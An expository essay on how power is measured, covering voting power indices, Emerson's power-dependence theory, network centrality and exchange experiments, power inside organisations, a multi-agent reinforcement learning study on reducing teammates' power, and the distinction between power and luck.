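*A recursive measure of voting power that satisfies reasonable postulates* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2024) quantifies partial efficacy. Members leave a successful coalition one at a time, each picked at random from those whose departure would not make it fail, until every remaining member is pivotal. A member's efficacy in the original coalition is the probability that she is still there at the end.

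The definition is recursive because a member's efficacy in a large coalition depends on her efficacy in smaller ones. Let e(i, S) be member i's efficacy in a successful coalition S. It is 0 if she is not in S and 1 if she is pivotal there. Otherwise,

e(i, S) = the average of e(i, T),

where T ranges over the successful coalitions that remain when one member leaves S. If all three assassins push, removing one leaves a pair in which both are pivotal. Each assassin is in two of the three possible pairs, so his efficacy is 2/3. On the committee of seven, each member of the majority has an efficacy of 4/5 and each opponent has 0.

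A person can also contribute to a failure by staying away. The method is the same, except that we bring absent people in one at a time as long as the job remains undone. A member's power is her average efficacy over all the combinations of people who might take part.

In the three-person job, the coordinator has an efficacy of 1 in six of the eight possible combinations of participants. Her efficacy is 0 when she turns up alone and the job fails, and 2/3 when nobody takes part, because the two specialists' absence would also have stopped the job. Her average is 5/6, or about 0.83. Each specialist has an efficacy of 1 in two combinations, 1/2 when all three take part, 1/3 when nobody does, and 0 in the rest, for an average of about 0.35. Penrose's figures were lower, 0.75 and 0.25, because they left out partial contributions.

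Abizadeh and Vetta support the measure by showing that it satisfies several postulates, or conditions that they think any reasonable measure should meet. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, the 2021 version of the paper, lists six of them:

- Iso-invariance: changing the members' names does not change their power.
- Dummy: a member has no power if and only if she is never decisive, and adding such a member leaves everyone else's power unchanged.
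- Dominance: a member who could replace another in any successful coalition has at least as much power.
- Donation: a member does not gain power by giving votes away.
- Minimum-power bloc: people who merge into a bloc have at least as much power together as any of them had alone.
- Quarrel: two members do not gain power by ceasing to cooperate.

*The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) adds five conditions about members who, like the coordinator, can stop anything from passing. Penrose's measure fails four of the five, the Shapley–Shubik index fails two, and the recursive measure satisfies all five.

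The Penrose measure can understate the power to block a proposal. In a committee of ten that needs unanimity, every member has a veto, but each scores only 1/512 because a member is pivotal only when the other nine all vote yes. The recursive measure gives each member about 0.10, because everyone who votes against a failed proposal gets part of the credit. The Shapley–Shubik index also gives each member 0.10, but it would give the same score under majority rule.

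These postulates are useful for ruling out measures but less useful for choosing among the rest. Someone who thinks that power means making a difference could accept every postulate and still see no reason to count partial contributions.

### Willing and unwilling helpers

Penrose's figures for the job assume that all eight coalitions are equally likely. He admitted that this does not match how people usually think of voting, but argued that an elected representative's future decisions are hard to predict, so voting is more random than it looks to the voter. Banzhaf claimed to make no assumption about which combinations are likely. Felsenthal and Machover reply that without such an assumption, he had no reason to give them all equal weight.

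Leech offers a better defence, that the assumption describes people's rights rather than their behaviour. Every member may vote either way, and equal probabilities show what the rules alone give each of them. This makes sense for someone designing a constitution without knowing who will serve under it. Coleman likewise thought that a measure based on the rules could help predict behaviour but was not enough on its own.

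Even with no information about the members, we can treat them alike in more than one way. In 1977, Philip Straffin supposed that all members share the same probability p of saying yes, and that p could be anything from 0 to 1. In the job, the coordinator is pivotal unless both specialists stay away. The probability of this is 1 − (1 − p)², which averages 2/3 over all values of p. A specialist is pivotal if the coordinator comes and the other specialist does not, which has probability p(1 − p) and averages 1/6. These averages match Shapley and Shubik's figures, so we can read those figures as measures of influence among people who tend to be willing or unwilling together. Felsenthal and Machover object that this treats voters as clones and so assumes something about them that is not in the rules.

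A coordinator planning next week's work knows the rules and also how likely each person is to take part. The table uses these actual probabilities and assumes that people decide independently. Each cell gives the figures for the coordinator, the first specialist and the second specialist, in that order.

| Probability of taking part | Chance of being pivotal | Recursive measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.83, 0.35, 0.35 |
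| 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.95, 0.45, 0.09 | 0.95, 0.65, 0.29 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 |

In the second row, the first specialist is five times as likely to be pivotal as the second, although the job gives them identical roles. A specialist's chance of being pivotal is the probability that the coordinator comes and the other specialist does not, so it does not depend on his own willingness. The first specialist's chance is higher only because the second is less reliable. Braham and Steffen (2002) study a related effect in voting, where a member with more votes can have less measured power than one with fewer when some members' choices are correlated.

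When everyone is certain to come, neither specialist is ever pivotal, and the objection about the three assassins applies in full. The recursive measure avoids this objection by giving each specialist 1/2. Beisbart (2008), in *Groups Can Make a Difference*, instead proposes a series of measures that also count how far a voter can join groups that make a difference. The two specialists are such a group, since they can stop the job by leaving together, though neither can stop it by leaving alone. Beisbart recommends these measures especially when votes are not independent.

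When we use real probabilities, the recursive measure reflects what a person is likely to contribute rather than what he could contribute, so it would miss unused power such as Mill's over his wife. Suppose the others are certain to come, and the second specialist decides to stay at home. His score falls from 1/2 to 0, though he could have come as easily as before. We could correct this by calculating each person's score as if he were certain to take part. The second specialist would then score 1/2 whether or not he meant to come.

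## Dependence in organisations, networks and artificial teams

A specialist who dislikes the coordinator's terms may be able to work for somebody else. Counting the coalitions in which each person is pivotal misses this option, because it covers only what the three can do together. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), the sociologist Richard Emerson made such outside options part of the definition of power. His main idea is that A has power over B because B needs something that A can provide or withhold.

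### Emerson's principle

Emerson writes P(A, B) for A's power over B and D(B, A) for B's dependence on A. His principle is

P(A, B) = D(B, A).

B depends more on A the more B wants goals that A can help with, and less the more easily B can reach them without A. Alternatives reduce dependence less when they are harder to use. An employee depends less on her employer if other firms would hire her, but not much less if they are all three hours away. Emerson admits that these two factors closely resemble demand and supply, but he prefers to speak of dependence because the word also covers a child who wants a playmate or a nation that wants its neighbour to respect a treaty. He leaves open how the two factors combine, which he thinks is a question for experiments.

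A simple measure of one person's dependence on another is how far the first person's chance of success would fall if the other withdrew. Suppose all three people want the job done equally, and each takes part with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If the coordinator does her own part, her chance of success is 0.99. If one of the specialists withdrew, it would be 0.9, so her dependence on him is 0.09. A specialist who does his part has a 0.9 chance of success, which would fall to zero if the coordinator withdrew, so his dependence on her is 0.9. By Emerson's principle, she has ten times as much power over him as he has over her. Emerson calls the difference, here 0.81, a power advantage.

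Emerson defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, which is close to Weber's definition. He also traces this power to B's dependence on A. On Dahl's measure, the coordinator has no power over a specialist who would come whether she called him or not, whereas on Emerson's she has more power over him the keener he is, because he wants something that he can get only with her. She could use this power to make him do something else, such as work on a Sunday. Emerson deliberately allows for dependence in one matter to give power in another, and his example is a person drawn into crime by someone they depend on for love and respect.

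Emerson also disagrees with the early Hobbes, who thought that equal powers destroy each other. Emerson points out that when two people depend on each other equally and deeply, each may have profound control over the other, even if neither dominates. Nathan Leopold and Richard Loeb, the Chicago students who committed a murder together in 1924, depended on each other in this way. Two casual friends also depend on each other equally, but far less.

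Emerson thought it was "vacant" to say that someone has power without saying over whom, since a person can have power over one neighbour while another has power over them. This goes too far if power includes the capacity to get a roof mended, which need not be power over anyone in particular. It is still a fair warning to researchers who rank the people in a town from most to least powerful.

### What the weaker side can do

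Emerson expects people who discover a power advantage to use it, and those at a disadvantage to react. There are four ways to restore the balance, because each side's dependence has two factors. In the three-person job, a specialist could lose interest in the work or find another coordinator. He could also make the coordinator care more about working with him, for example by giving her prestige, which Emerson notes takes little to give and is highly valued by many who receive it. Or the specialists could agree that neither will come without the other. The coordinator's dependence on each specialist alone was only 0.09, but if both withdraw together, her chance of success falls from 0.99 to zero. Emerson interprets Marx's call to the workers of the world as an appeal for this last remedy.

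A specialist might instead persuade himself that working on Sundays is good for him. Emerson calls this cost reduction. He distinguishes it from the four remedies because it makes a demand less painful but leaves the specialist just as dependent, so the coordinator can still make another demand next week.

Emerson illustrates the remedies with children. Two children who have nobody else to play with will probably take turns choosing the game. If a third child moves into the neighbourhood and befriends only the first, the first child needs the second less and slowly comes to dominate. The second child can restore the balance by making friends with the newcomer. Friendship alone doesn't help the specialists, however, because neither can do the coordinator's part, so they have to refuse together.

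The theory also suggests why groups value some members more than others. Emerson suspects that a baseball team prizes its pitcher over its centre fielder mainly because good pitchers are harder to find, and that people's ideas about which roles are important come from this scarcity. He also reports two experiments that support other parts of the theory. People conformed more to a group the more they had invested in it, and less when other groups accepted them.

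### Dependence among artificial agents

In the 1990s, Cristiano Castelfranchi, Jaime Sichman and Rosaria Conte applied the idea of dependence to computer programs that pursue goals. In their approach, an agent depends on another for a goal if its plan needs an action that it cannot perform but the other can. *Contextual and Possibilistic Reasoning for Coalition Formation* (Bikakis and Caire, 2020) describes how researchers draw these relations as a network, with arrows linking agents to actions and labels naming the goals. In this literature, power means the ability to fulfil a goal.

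Dependence is one-sided when one agent needs another who does not need it. It is mutual when two agents need each other for the same goal, and reciprocal when they need each other for different goals. Suppose the second specialist has moved abroad. If the coordinator and the remaining specialist both want to mend the roof of a club they belong to, their dependence is mutual. If the coordinator wants the roof mended and the specialist wants her to do his tax return, it is reciprocal. If he wants nothing that she can provide, it is one-sided, and she has to rely on his goodwill.

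These differences affect how far each can rely on the other. With mutual dependence, neither can let the other down and still get the roof mended. With reciprocal dependence, one of them will probably receive help first, and may then be tempted to leave without helping the other. They might need a contract, or at least a reason to expect to deal with each other again.

When both specialists are available, the coordinator depends on having one of them but not on either in particular, and a network that recorded only pairs would not show this. Bikakis and Caire's method lists all the coalitions in which the agents could reach their goals, then compares them by a further requirement, such as how much electricity each coalition of robots would use. An early version assumed that every agent would succeed at its task. In their 2020 paper, Bikakis and Caire attach a degree of certainty to each dependence.

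These degrees come from possibility theory and are not probabilities, so a plan is as certain as its least certain step. A plan that needs two steps with a certainty of 0.9 each has a certainty of 0.9, whereas two independent steps with a probability of 0.9 each would both succeed with probability 0.81. Possibility theory is useful when an engineer can rank the robots by reliability but has no record of how often they fail. However, it would not distinguish a plan with two doubtful steps from one with twenty equally doubtful steps. Agents must also be willing to act as well as able to. Bikakis and Caire note that a coalition can achieve its purpose only if its members adopt the coalition's goals in addition to their own.

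### Strong contacts and weak ones

A person's alternatives are usually other people, who have alternatives of their own. To find out how much a specialist depends on the coordinator, we may need to know who else wants to hire him, and whom else they could hire. Bonacich (1987), in *Power and Centrality*, deals with this by calculating the scores of everyone in a network together. The score of person i is

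cᵢ = Σ (α + βcⱼ),

where the sum covers everyone j with whom i has a direct link. The number α only sets the scale, and we can let it be 1. The number β determines how much the scores of a person's contacts matter, and whether it is good or bad for her if they are high. If β is zero, each person's score is just her number of contacts.

Suppose five people stand in a line and each can deal only with those next to them. The table gives their scores for four values of β.

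| β | First | Second | Middle | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −0.25 | 0.62 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 1.54 | 0.62 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

When β is +0.5, the person in the middle has two contacts with scores of 14, so her own score is 2 × (1 + 0.5 × 14) = 16. When β is −0.5, the same two contacts have scores of 2, and because their scores now lower hers, her score is 2 × (1 − 0.5 × 2) = 0.

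A positive β suits settings where it helps to have strong contacts. If the five people are passing on news, a person benefits from knowing somebody who hears a lot. Bonacich shows that β can then be read as the probability that a person passes a message on, and the score as the expected number of messages that result when someone tells all her contacts.

The same reasoning applies to orders. In Bonacich's example, A commands only B, while B commands both C and D. With α equal to 1, B's score is always 2 and A's is 1 + 2β. B has more influence when β is low, meaning that subordinates rarely pass orders on, but A overtakes B once β exceeds a half. This answers a critic's complaint that an older measure would probably rank the head of the secretarial pool above the president of the organisation.

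A negative β suits bargaining, where a person can get a better price from a partner who has nobody else to deal with. The second and fourth people in the line each have such a partner at the end, so they score highest when β is negative. The person in the middle can deal only with these two, and both can deal with someone else instead.

### The exchange experiments

Bonacich was trying to explain a 1983 result by Karen Cook and colleagues. They had people in a network bargain over points, and each person could make only one deal per round. Two people with a good link could divide 24 points if they agreed on how, while other links were worth 8. The experiment used a network of five positions, in which the good links formed a line like the one above. Cook and colleagues also simulated bargaining in this network and three larger ones.

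All the usual measures of centrality rank the middle position highest, but the people next to the ends did best. The table shows how many of the 24 points people in these intermediate positions kept on average, depending on whom they dealt with.

| Network | From the central person | From a person at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 positions, experiment | 13.97 | 15.43 |
| 5 positions, simulation | 16.96 | 17.94 |
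| 7 positions, simulation | 15.21 | 16.97 |
| 10 positions, simulation | 18.60 | 19.22 |
| 13 positions, simulation | 19.34 | 20.00 |

An equal split would give them 12. In the line of five, the second and fourth people are the only good partners for the other three, so at least one of those three must miss out in every round. They probably accept less because they fear being left out. This is Emerson's principle applied to several people at once, even though nobody can give orders.

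Cook and colleagues had expected the central person and those at the edge to be equally weak, but the central person did slightly better. She kept about 10 points in a typical deal in the experiment, while a person at the end of the line kept about 8.6. Bonacich presents this difference as a success for his formula, but whether the formula predicts it depends on β. At −0.25, the middle position scores twice as much as an end. At −0.5, both score zero. At −0.55, the middle scores −2.16 and each end scores −1.08, so their order is reversed. According to RDocumentation, which explains software that calculates the scores, they are rather unstable when β changes, particularly when it is negative, and researchers should have a reason for the value they choose. Researchers were still arguing about how to choose β in 2011, when Bonacich replied to a critique by Simon Rodan.

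The formula also gives the wrong order for the network of seven, in which one central person has three contacts, each with one further contact at the edge. Whatever β is, the scores of the centre, the middle and the edge are in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, so the central person comes first even though her three contacts made the best deals. Bonacich gets the right order by letting the people at the edge affect their neighbours' scores but not the other way round, a change he admits is ad hoc. The experiments therefore give good evidence that a central position can be a poor one for bargaining, but weaker evidence for this formula, because Bonacich knew the results when he designed it.

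For the three-person job, a β of −0.5 gives the coordinator 2 and each specialist 0, in line with Emerson. But the network would look the same if the job needed both specialists. Each of them would then be as hard to replace as the coordinator, and either could hold out for more money. Cook and colleagues distinguished networks in which a deal with one person rules out a deal with another from networks in which one deal is worthless without the other. Bonacich uses a negative β for the first kind and a positive β for the second. At +0.5, the coordinator still comes first, with a score of 6 to each specialist's 4. That may be right if the specialists can communicate only through her, but it seems hard to justify for a job that any of the three could stop.

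Bonacich also warns that the scores may be very misleading if people differ in ways the network does not show, such as the value of what they have to offer or the rights that go with their jobs.

### Who needs whom inside an organisation

In *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), the American telephone executive Chester Barnard argued that an order has authority only if its recipient accepts it. To accept an order, people must understand it, be able to carry it out, and believe that it fits both the organisation's purpose and their own interests. Barnard thought that most everyday orders fall within a "zone of indifference", where people obey without thinking. A manager may therefore seem to have authority of her own until she gives an order outside this zone.

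Emerson makes a similar point about a university dean, who can make a professor hand in his grades on time because the rest of the faculty agree that he should. If she told him to polish her car, they would side with him. Her authority is the support of a coalition, so it extends only to demands that the coalition backs.

Managers also depend on their staff for things they cannot get by giving orders. In *Sources of Power of Lower Participants in Complex Organizations* (1962), the sociologist David Mechanic gave the example of attendants in a mental hospital. The doctors were seldom on the wards, so they needed the attendants to tell them about the patients and keep order. Attendants who disliked a reform could make a doctor's work very difficult by withholding this help. Mechanic thought that lower-ranking staff gain power from their access to information, people and equipment, and that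 they have more power when they are hard to replace. A secretary who is the only person who understands the filing system may have more influence than her job title suggests.

Other researchers tried to measure dependence between whole departments. Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, proposed that a department is powerful if it deals with uncertainty that would otherwise disrupt other departments, their work is closely connected to its own, and nobody else could do what it does. For example, a maintenance department would have great power in a factory where machines often break down and the operators cannot repair them.

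Hinings, Hickson and colleagues tested this in *Structural Conditions of Intraorganizational Power* (1974). They used interviews and questionnaires to study 28 departments, four in each of seven manufacturing organisations. Coping with uncertainty was the factor most closely related to power. How quickly the organisation's work would stop without the department came second, and how hard the department was to replace came third. This fits Emerson's theory fairly well, although he might have expected replaceability to rank higher. The sample was small, so the order of the factors could easily have been different in other organisations.

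In *The Bases and Use of Power in Organizational Decision Making* (1974), Gerald Salancik and Jeffrey Pfeffer studied 29 departments at the University of Illinois. They measured each department's power by asking department heads to rate it and by counting the department's seats on important university committees. They reported that departments with more power tended to bring in more outside grants and contracts. National prestige and the size of the graduate programme were also related to power. The university needed the grant money, so it depended on the departments that could attract it.

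In a companion paper of the same year, *Organizational Decision Making as a Political Process*, Pfeffer and Salancik found that powerful departments also got a larger share of the university's budget. Departments with more students or better researchers might deserve more money, so they accounted for each department's workload, national ranking and faculty size, and the relationship remained. They also found that a powerful department's budget depended less on how many students wanted its courses.

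These controls weaken the objection that budgets reflect merit, but they cannot remove it. A national ranking is a crude measure of a department's quality, and committee members may know things about their colleagues that it leaves out. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because money helps a department win grants and hire people who are likely to be asked to sit on committees. A budget can also reflect both merit and power. A department that earns grants deserves some of the money, and it may also get its way because nobody wants to lose it.

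### Knowing who matters, and being thought to matter

People can use dependence to their advantage only if they know who depends on whom. In *Assessing the Political Landscape* (1990), David Krackhardt asked the 36 employees of a small firm whom they went to for advice and whom they thought everyone else went to. He compared the two sets of answers to measure how accurately each person understood the advice network. Colleagues rated people who understood it accurately as more powerful, even allowing for their rank and their own place in the network. Knowing who was friends with whom made no such difference.

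A coordinator with this knowledge could speak first to the specialist the others listened to. But power could also lead to the knowledge, since powerful people are often consulted and may learn about the network as a result. Krackhardt's findings are consistent with both explanations, because he measured knowledge and power at the same time.

His measure of power was also a measure of reputation, like the ratings by heads of department in Illinois. Emerson had raised the problem in 1962, when he endorsed Raymond Wolfinger's criticism of Floyd Hunter's study of community power and asked whether rankings of this kind reveal anything more than a halo effect. People may think a colleague is powerful because he has a large office or talks confidently in meetings, and may overlook those who, like Mechanic's attendants, get their way by being slow to cooperate.

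Hobbes offers a partial answer. He counted even a reputation for power as power, because it attracts help. If everyone in a firm believes that a manager can get people promoted, they will do her favours, which will make the belief partly true. A survey of reputations would then detect some real power, though it could not distinguish her from a manager whom many admire but nobody would go out of their way to help. Salancik and Pfeffer used committee seats as a second measure, which gives some protection against this error. However, reputation may also influence who gets a seat.

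Experimenters can avoid part of the problem by deciding who has alternatives. Felicia Pratto's *On power and empowerment* (2015) describes a study in which Olekalns and Smith had pairs of people act out a job interview, after telling them either that there were plenty of other jobs or that there were plenty of other candidates. The alternatives did not depend on anybody's merit or reputation, and both sides had choices to make. Pratto has more doubts about the popular method of asking people to write about a time when they had power over someone. It may well change how they feel, but it does not show what they understand by power, or whether they mean the same thing by it as the researcher does.

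### Teaching artificial agents to need one another less

With artificial agents, researchers can calculate dependence directly by changing what one agent does and running the program again. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, used this method to reduce the power that team members had over each other. The teams were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to repeat those that earn rewards. Li and Dennis worried that a team trained only to do its task well would often come to rely on a single member, and would collapse if that member broke down or began working against the team.

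They define agent j's power over agent i as the reward i can expect if j behaves as usual, minus the reward i can expect if j spends one step doing the worst it can to i and then goes back to normal. As in Emerson's theory, j's power over i is what i stands to lose. If all three people always take part in the three-person job and each gets a reward of 1 for finishing it, the coordinator has a power of 1 over each specialist. A specialist has no power over her or over the other specialist, because the job would get done without him.

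The agents then learn to maximise

reward for the task − λ × power of others over the agent,

where λ is the weight they give to safety. When there are several teammates, Li and Dennis use the average of their powers. Suppose an agent can choose a risky action, which earns 3 but earns nothing if its partner attacks, or a safe one, which earns 2 whatever the partner does. Its partner has a power of 3 over it in the first case and none in the second. The risky action is therefore worth 3 − 3λ and the safe one 2, so the agent should play safe if λ is greater than 1/3. Li and Dennis proved that giving power a weight of λ is equivalent to preparing for a game in which, with probability λ, an adversary takes over a teammate for one step.

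Li and Dennis found that applying the penalty only at the start of the game is not enough. An agent that planned for one betrayal in this way would stop being careful once it had happened, because its plan did not allow for another. The agents would therefore trust one another most just after one of them had failed. Li and Dennis avoided this by applying the penalty in every situation the agents might reach.

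They tested two methods of training in a simulated kitchen. One cook could fetch only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needed three of the same ingredient. Each cook could use a shared pot nearby or walk to a private pot farther away. Together they could make nine soups in the time available if one used the shared pot and the other a private one, but only eight if both used private pots. In the faster plan, however, the cook using the private pot walked past the shared pot and could ruin the soup by dropping in the wrong ingredient, which nobody could take out.

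One method subtracted the penalty from the cooks' rewards at every step. The other occasionally made a cook's partner act against the cook during training. The results below are averages over five runs with λ at 0.25.

| Training | Reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 104.9 | 217.1 | 203.8 |
| Occasional sabotage | 94.2 | 118.4 | 71.1 |
| Penalty at every step | 94.4 | 86.0 | 76.6 |

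The penalty reduced each cook's power over the other by about 60 per cent and lowered the reward by a tenth, roughly the difference between making nine soups and making eight. In Emerson's terms, the cooks became less dependent on each other by using an alternative, which required a longer walk.

Whether the lost reward is worth accepting depends on what could go wrong. In a second version, the pots were test tubes, and mixing the wrong chemicals caused an explosion that lost 100,000 points. Li and Dennis set λ at 0.0001. Agents trained only on the task earned 104.7 but often left each other able to cause an explosion. The penalty reduced the average power over each agent from more than 100,000 to less than 140, and the reward fell to 94.2. Giving up about ten points per run makes sense if a partner would otherwise cause an explosion more than about once in 10,000 runs. Training with sabotage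 did not work here because, at a rate of one hostile act in 10,000 steps, the agents rarely encountered the danger they were supposed to learn about. One agent's average power over the other was still almost 300,000.

The measure gives no power to a partner who is already doing as much harm as it can, because it could not make things any worse, and a great deal to one who has been helpful for years. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out what could go wrong, but it conflicts with the ordinary view that a constant bully has power over his victim. The measure considers one agent at a time, so it would miss the two specialists' ability to stop the job by leaving together. It also covers only a single bad step, whereas a real saboteur might carry on. Li and Dennis leave longer sabotage to future work, and they tested the methods only in small games, mostly with two agents who shared the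 same reward. Heitzig and Potham's robot, two years later, was meant to increase power as well as limit it.

### Does power need a relationship?

Pratto thinks that Emerson and his successors were wrong to define power as a relation between people. She asks whether she has more power than Montezuma, the Aztec emperor. He could hire an army, but she can fly in an aeroplane and listen to Mozart. If power exists only within relationships, her question has no answer, because she and Montezuma never had a relationship.

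A follower of Emerson could accept this, since Emerson suspected that the idea of power in general, apart from any particular relationship, was meaningless. Pratto asks what she and Montezuma could each achieve. That is a question about power-to, which a theory of power-over need not answer.

Pratto's next example is an infant who depends completely on a devoted parent. The infant cannot leave, which suggests that it has no power. But its needs come first, which is usually a sign of power, and the parent is too committed to leave either. Pratto concludes that relational theories cannot determine which of them has more power. This is a serious problem for anyone who equates power with the freedom to leave. On Emerson's account, each depends very strongly on the other, the infant for food and the parent for the infant's happiness, so each has great power over the other. This account is more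 convincing for parents than for an aid agency that is committed to a country after a disaster, because the agency could meet its goals by helping somewhere else.

Pratto also sees a contradiction in the idea that people gain power both by needing nobody and by having relationships. Emerson's notation removes the contradiction by separating a person's dependence on others from their dependence on that person. A hermit who needs nobody is under nobody's power, but if nobody needs him, he has no power over anyone else.

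Pratto's case is stronger when she turns to how people become more powerful. She defines being empowered as being in a state where one's goals can be fulfilled, which depends on both a person's capacities and what her surroundings make possible. A stonemason, for example, needs both skill and stones that he can lift. Suppose the coordinator teaches one of the specialists to coordinate. Pratto calls relationships of this kind transformative, because the stronger party uses her abilities to develop somebody else's, and she gives parents, teachers and therapists as examples. In Emerson's theory, the coordinator has lost some power over the specialist because he now depends on her less, but the theory doesn't account for the additional roofs that will get mended. Similarly, two castaways who depend on each other equally are in perfect balance by Emerson's definition, even if they are both starving.

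A theory of dependence can explain why one person gives way to another, but it does not show whether either of them can live well. That does not make the theory wrong. Predicting how the specialists' fee negotiations will end means asking who could manage without whom, while helping the specialists means asking, as Pratto does, what they are still unable to do.

Emerson's first remedy reveals a difficulty in Pratto's own definition. A specialist who can't get work may stop wanting it. He then depends less on the coordinator, and because he has one fewer unfulfilled goal, he also seems more empowered in her sense, though his situation is no better. Pratto would reply that some goals are more basic than others and that power is ultimately for meeting survival needs. This addresses the case of someone who has given up hope of eating, but it is less clear what it implies about someone who has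 enough to eat and has given up hope of doing the work he was trained for.

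## Power or luck when others already want the same thing

A specialist who stops wanting work has changed his wishes to match what he gets. Other people can also, without meaning to, make events match an agent's wishes. Suppose the coordinator wants the footpath behind her house repaired, and the council repairs it because the mayor walks his dog there. She has got what she wanted through other people's work, but it would be odd to call this her power.

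Barry thought that theorists often mistake such cases for power. Abizadeh quotes him as wanting to separate people who do well by exercising power from "the passive beneficiaries of the activities of others". Dowding makes the same objection. If they are right, a measure that counts other people's help towards an agent's power may partly measure her luck.

### Luck and decisiveness

Barry divides a person's success into two parts, which Steven Lukes and LaDawn Haglund set out in *Power and Luck*. Luck is the probability that she gets what she wants without trying. Decisiveness is the amount by which trying raises that probability. So

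success = luck + decisiveness.

Suppose a committee of three decides by majority. If one member abstains and the other two disagree, they toss a coin. Each of a member's two colleagues agrees with her with probability q, independently of the other. If she votes, she loses only when both disagree with her, so her success is 1 − (1 − q)². If she abstains, she gets her way whenever both agree with her and half the time when they are split:

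luck = q² + ½ × 2q(1 − q) = q.

Her decisiveness is the difference between the two, which is q(1 − q).

| Chance that each colleague agrees | Success | Luck | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

As agreement rises from 0.5 to 0.9, she wins more often, but her vote is decisive less often. Her vote is equally decisive when her colleagues nearly always agree with her and when they hardly ever do.

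Barry thinks a person has more power the more opposition she can overcome, so he does not equate power with decisiveness in any one row. The committee member can overcome one opponent but not two, whatever her colleagues are like, so her power is the same in every row. Similarly, on his view, if Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful.

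The objection applies much more to the specialists than to the coordinator. Her luck in this sense is zero, even though her helpers are willing, because the three-person job never gets done without her. But if everyone takes part with probability 0.9, the other two would finish the job without a given specialist with probability 0.81, so most of his 0.9 chance of success is luck.

Even so, Barry would not say that the coordinator gains power when her specialists become more eager, since she still can't overcome any more opposition than before. A client choosing between two coordinators would still be wise to hire the one whose specialists will come. Saying that he is only choosing the luckier one seems strained, because neither coordinator would get anything done without acting.

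Dowding defines power as the probability of getting what one wants if one acts, taken over all the preferences that other people might have. This definition, too, makes a person's power independent of what others actually want. Read literally, however, it gives some power to people who have none. If every combination of the others' preferences is equally likely, the committee member scores 0.75, but an onlooker without a vote scores 0.5 because the decision goes her way half the time. Subtracting the onlooker's score from the member's gives what the vote adds, which is 0.25, the decisiveness in the second row.

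### Luck that comes from a social position

Some people are lucky more often than others, for reasons we can identify. Dowding calls a group systematically lucky if its members get what they want without having to act "because of the way society is structured". His main example is capitalists. Politicians who have to win the next election cannot risk the disruption of moving to a socialist economy, so capitalists keep their property without doing anything. Dowding says they may be powerful as well, and that the test is whether they could respond if somebody challenged their interests.

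He also warns against what he calls the blame fallacy, the assumption that if some people are powerless, others must be stopping them. A large group may fail to get what it wants simply because its members cannot organise. In Gary, Indiana, where US Steel polluted the air, residents may have feared that a local clean-air rule would cost them their jobs. Dowding thinks they needed national rules, so that no town would lose jobs to another, but winning such rules would have required many more people to act together.

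Lukes and Haglund accept that the powerful are not behind every misfortune, but they think calling an outcome luck ends the inquiry too early. A lottery win is luck, they argue, but if events match a group's interests year after year, we should ask what keeps producing the match. The Scandinavian countries distribute income very differently from many other capitalist countries, so political choices must affect how much capitalists get. Difficulties in organising also have causes. American workers find it hard to form unions partly because the law gives them little protection from being fired. In the American South, racism kept striking white miners from joining with black ones, which helped the mining companies whether or not they had planned it.

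These are good reasons to look for the origins of an advantage, but they do not show that everyone who enjoys it has power. Some advantages may come from the actions of so many people that none of them could have changed the result. In the dialogue *Nobody to Shoot?*, Clarissa Hayward and Lukes discuss housing in older American cities, where the market favours people who are wealthy or white. Lukes speaks of power only where identifiable agents could have made a difference, such as landlords who discriminate or officials who fail to act. Hayward thinks that students of power should also criticise constraints that nobody in particular controls, if people created them and could remove them.

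A white homeowner who came to want a racially mixed neighbourhood could not get one just by wanting it, so calling the housing pattern her power would be misleading. Calling it luck would be equally misleading if that implied nothing could be done about it, because an advantage can be unjust and open to reform without being any individual's power.

### Abizadeh's three tests

Barry and Dowding both count it as luck when someone gets what they want without acting. Abizadeh argues that it is sometimes power. He uses three tests, but only the first applies to every kind of power an agent can have.

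The welcome test showed that Mill had power over his wife. An agent passes it before the event if the outcome would come about were she to favour it, and after the event if she did favour it. She passes the intentional action test if the outcome comes about through something she intentionally does, and the linkage test if her favouring the outcome helps to explain why she does it. Suppose a driver swerves to avoid a dog and knocks down a rival's shop sign, to his delight. His intentional action caused an outcome he likes, but wanting the sign down wasn't why he swerved, so he fails the linkage test.

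The link between a person's wish for an outcome and the action that causes it can be quite loose. Abizadeh imagines a film producer who coerces actresses into sex. Women on his sets become afraid of him and defer to his artistic judgement, and years later he goes to prison. He intended neither result. But he likes the deference, and his wish for it is part of a general wish to subordinate women, which also explains the coercion. Abizadeh concludes that the producer exercised power in bringing about the deference, but not in bringing about his imprisonment, which he did not want.

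Agential power has to pass all three tests, while elicitory power has to pass only the welcome test, in both its versions. Abizadeh calls elicitory power structural power when an agent has it because of her position in a social structure.

Abizadeh gives the example of a society where people notice how those with light skin wish to be treated and treat them accordingly. A man with darker skin buys a lightening cream and gets the same treatment. He has used agential power to get this treatment, and Abizadeh says that he is only copying a power that people with light skin have without doing anything.

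Dowding could reply that people can also work to become lucky. A vegetarian might move to a town full of vegetarian restaurants. She exercises power by moving, but after that she just lives in a convenient place. Her case differs from that of a light-skinned man in Abizadeh's society. If she began to want meat, the restaurants would still serve vegetarian food, whereas the people in his society would treat him differently if he wanted them to.

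### The godfather

The same question distinguishes the mafia godfather, whose henchmen work out what he would want and do it without being told, from a committee member whose colleagues always agree with her. By Barry's definitions, both have a luck of 1 and a decisiveness of zero. If she changed her mind and her colleagues didn't, her luck would fall to zero. But the godfather's luck would stay at 1 if he wanted the police officer spared instead, because his henchmen would spare the officer.

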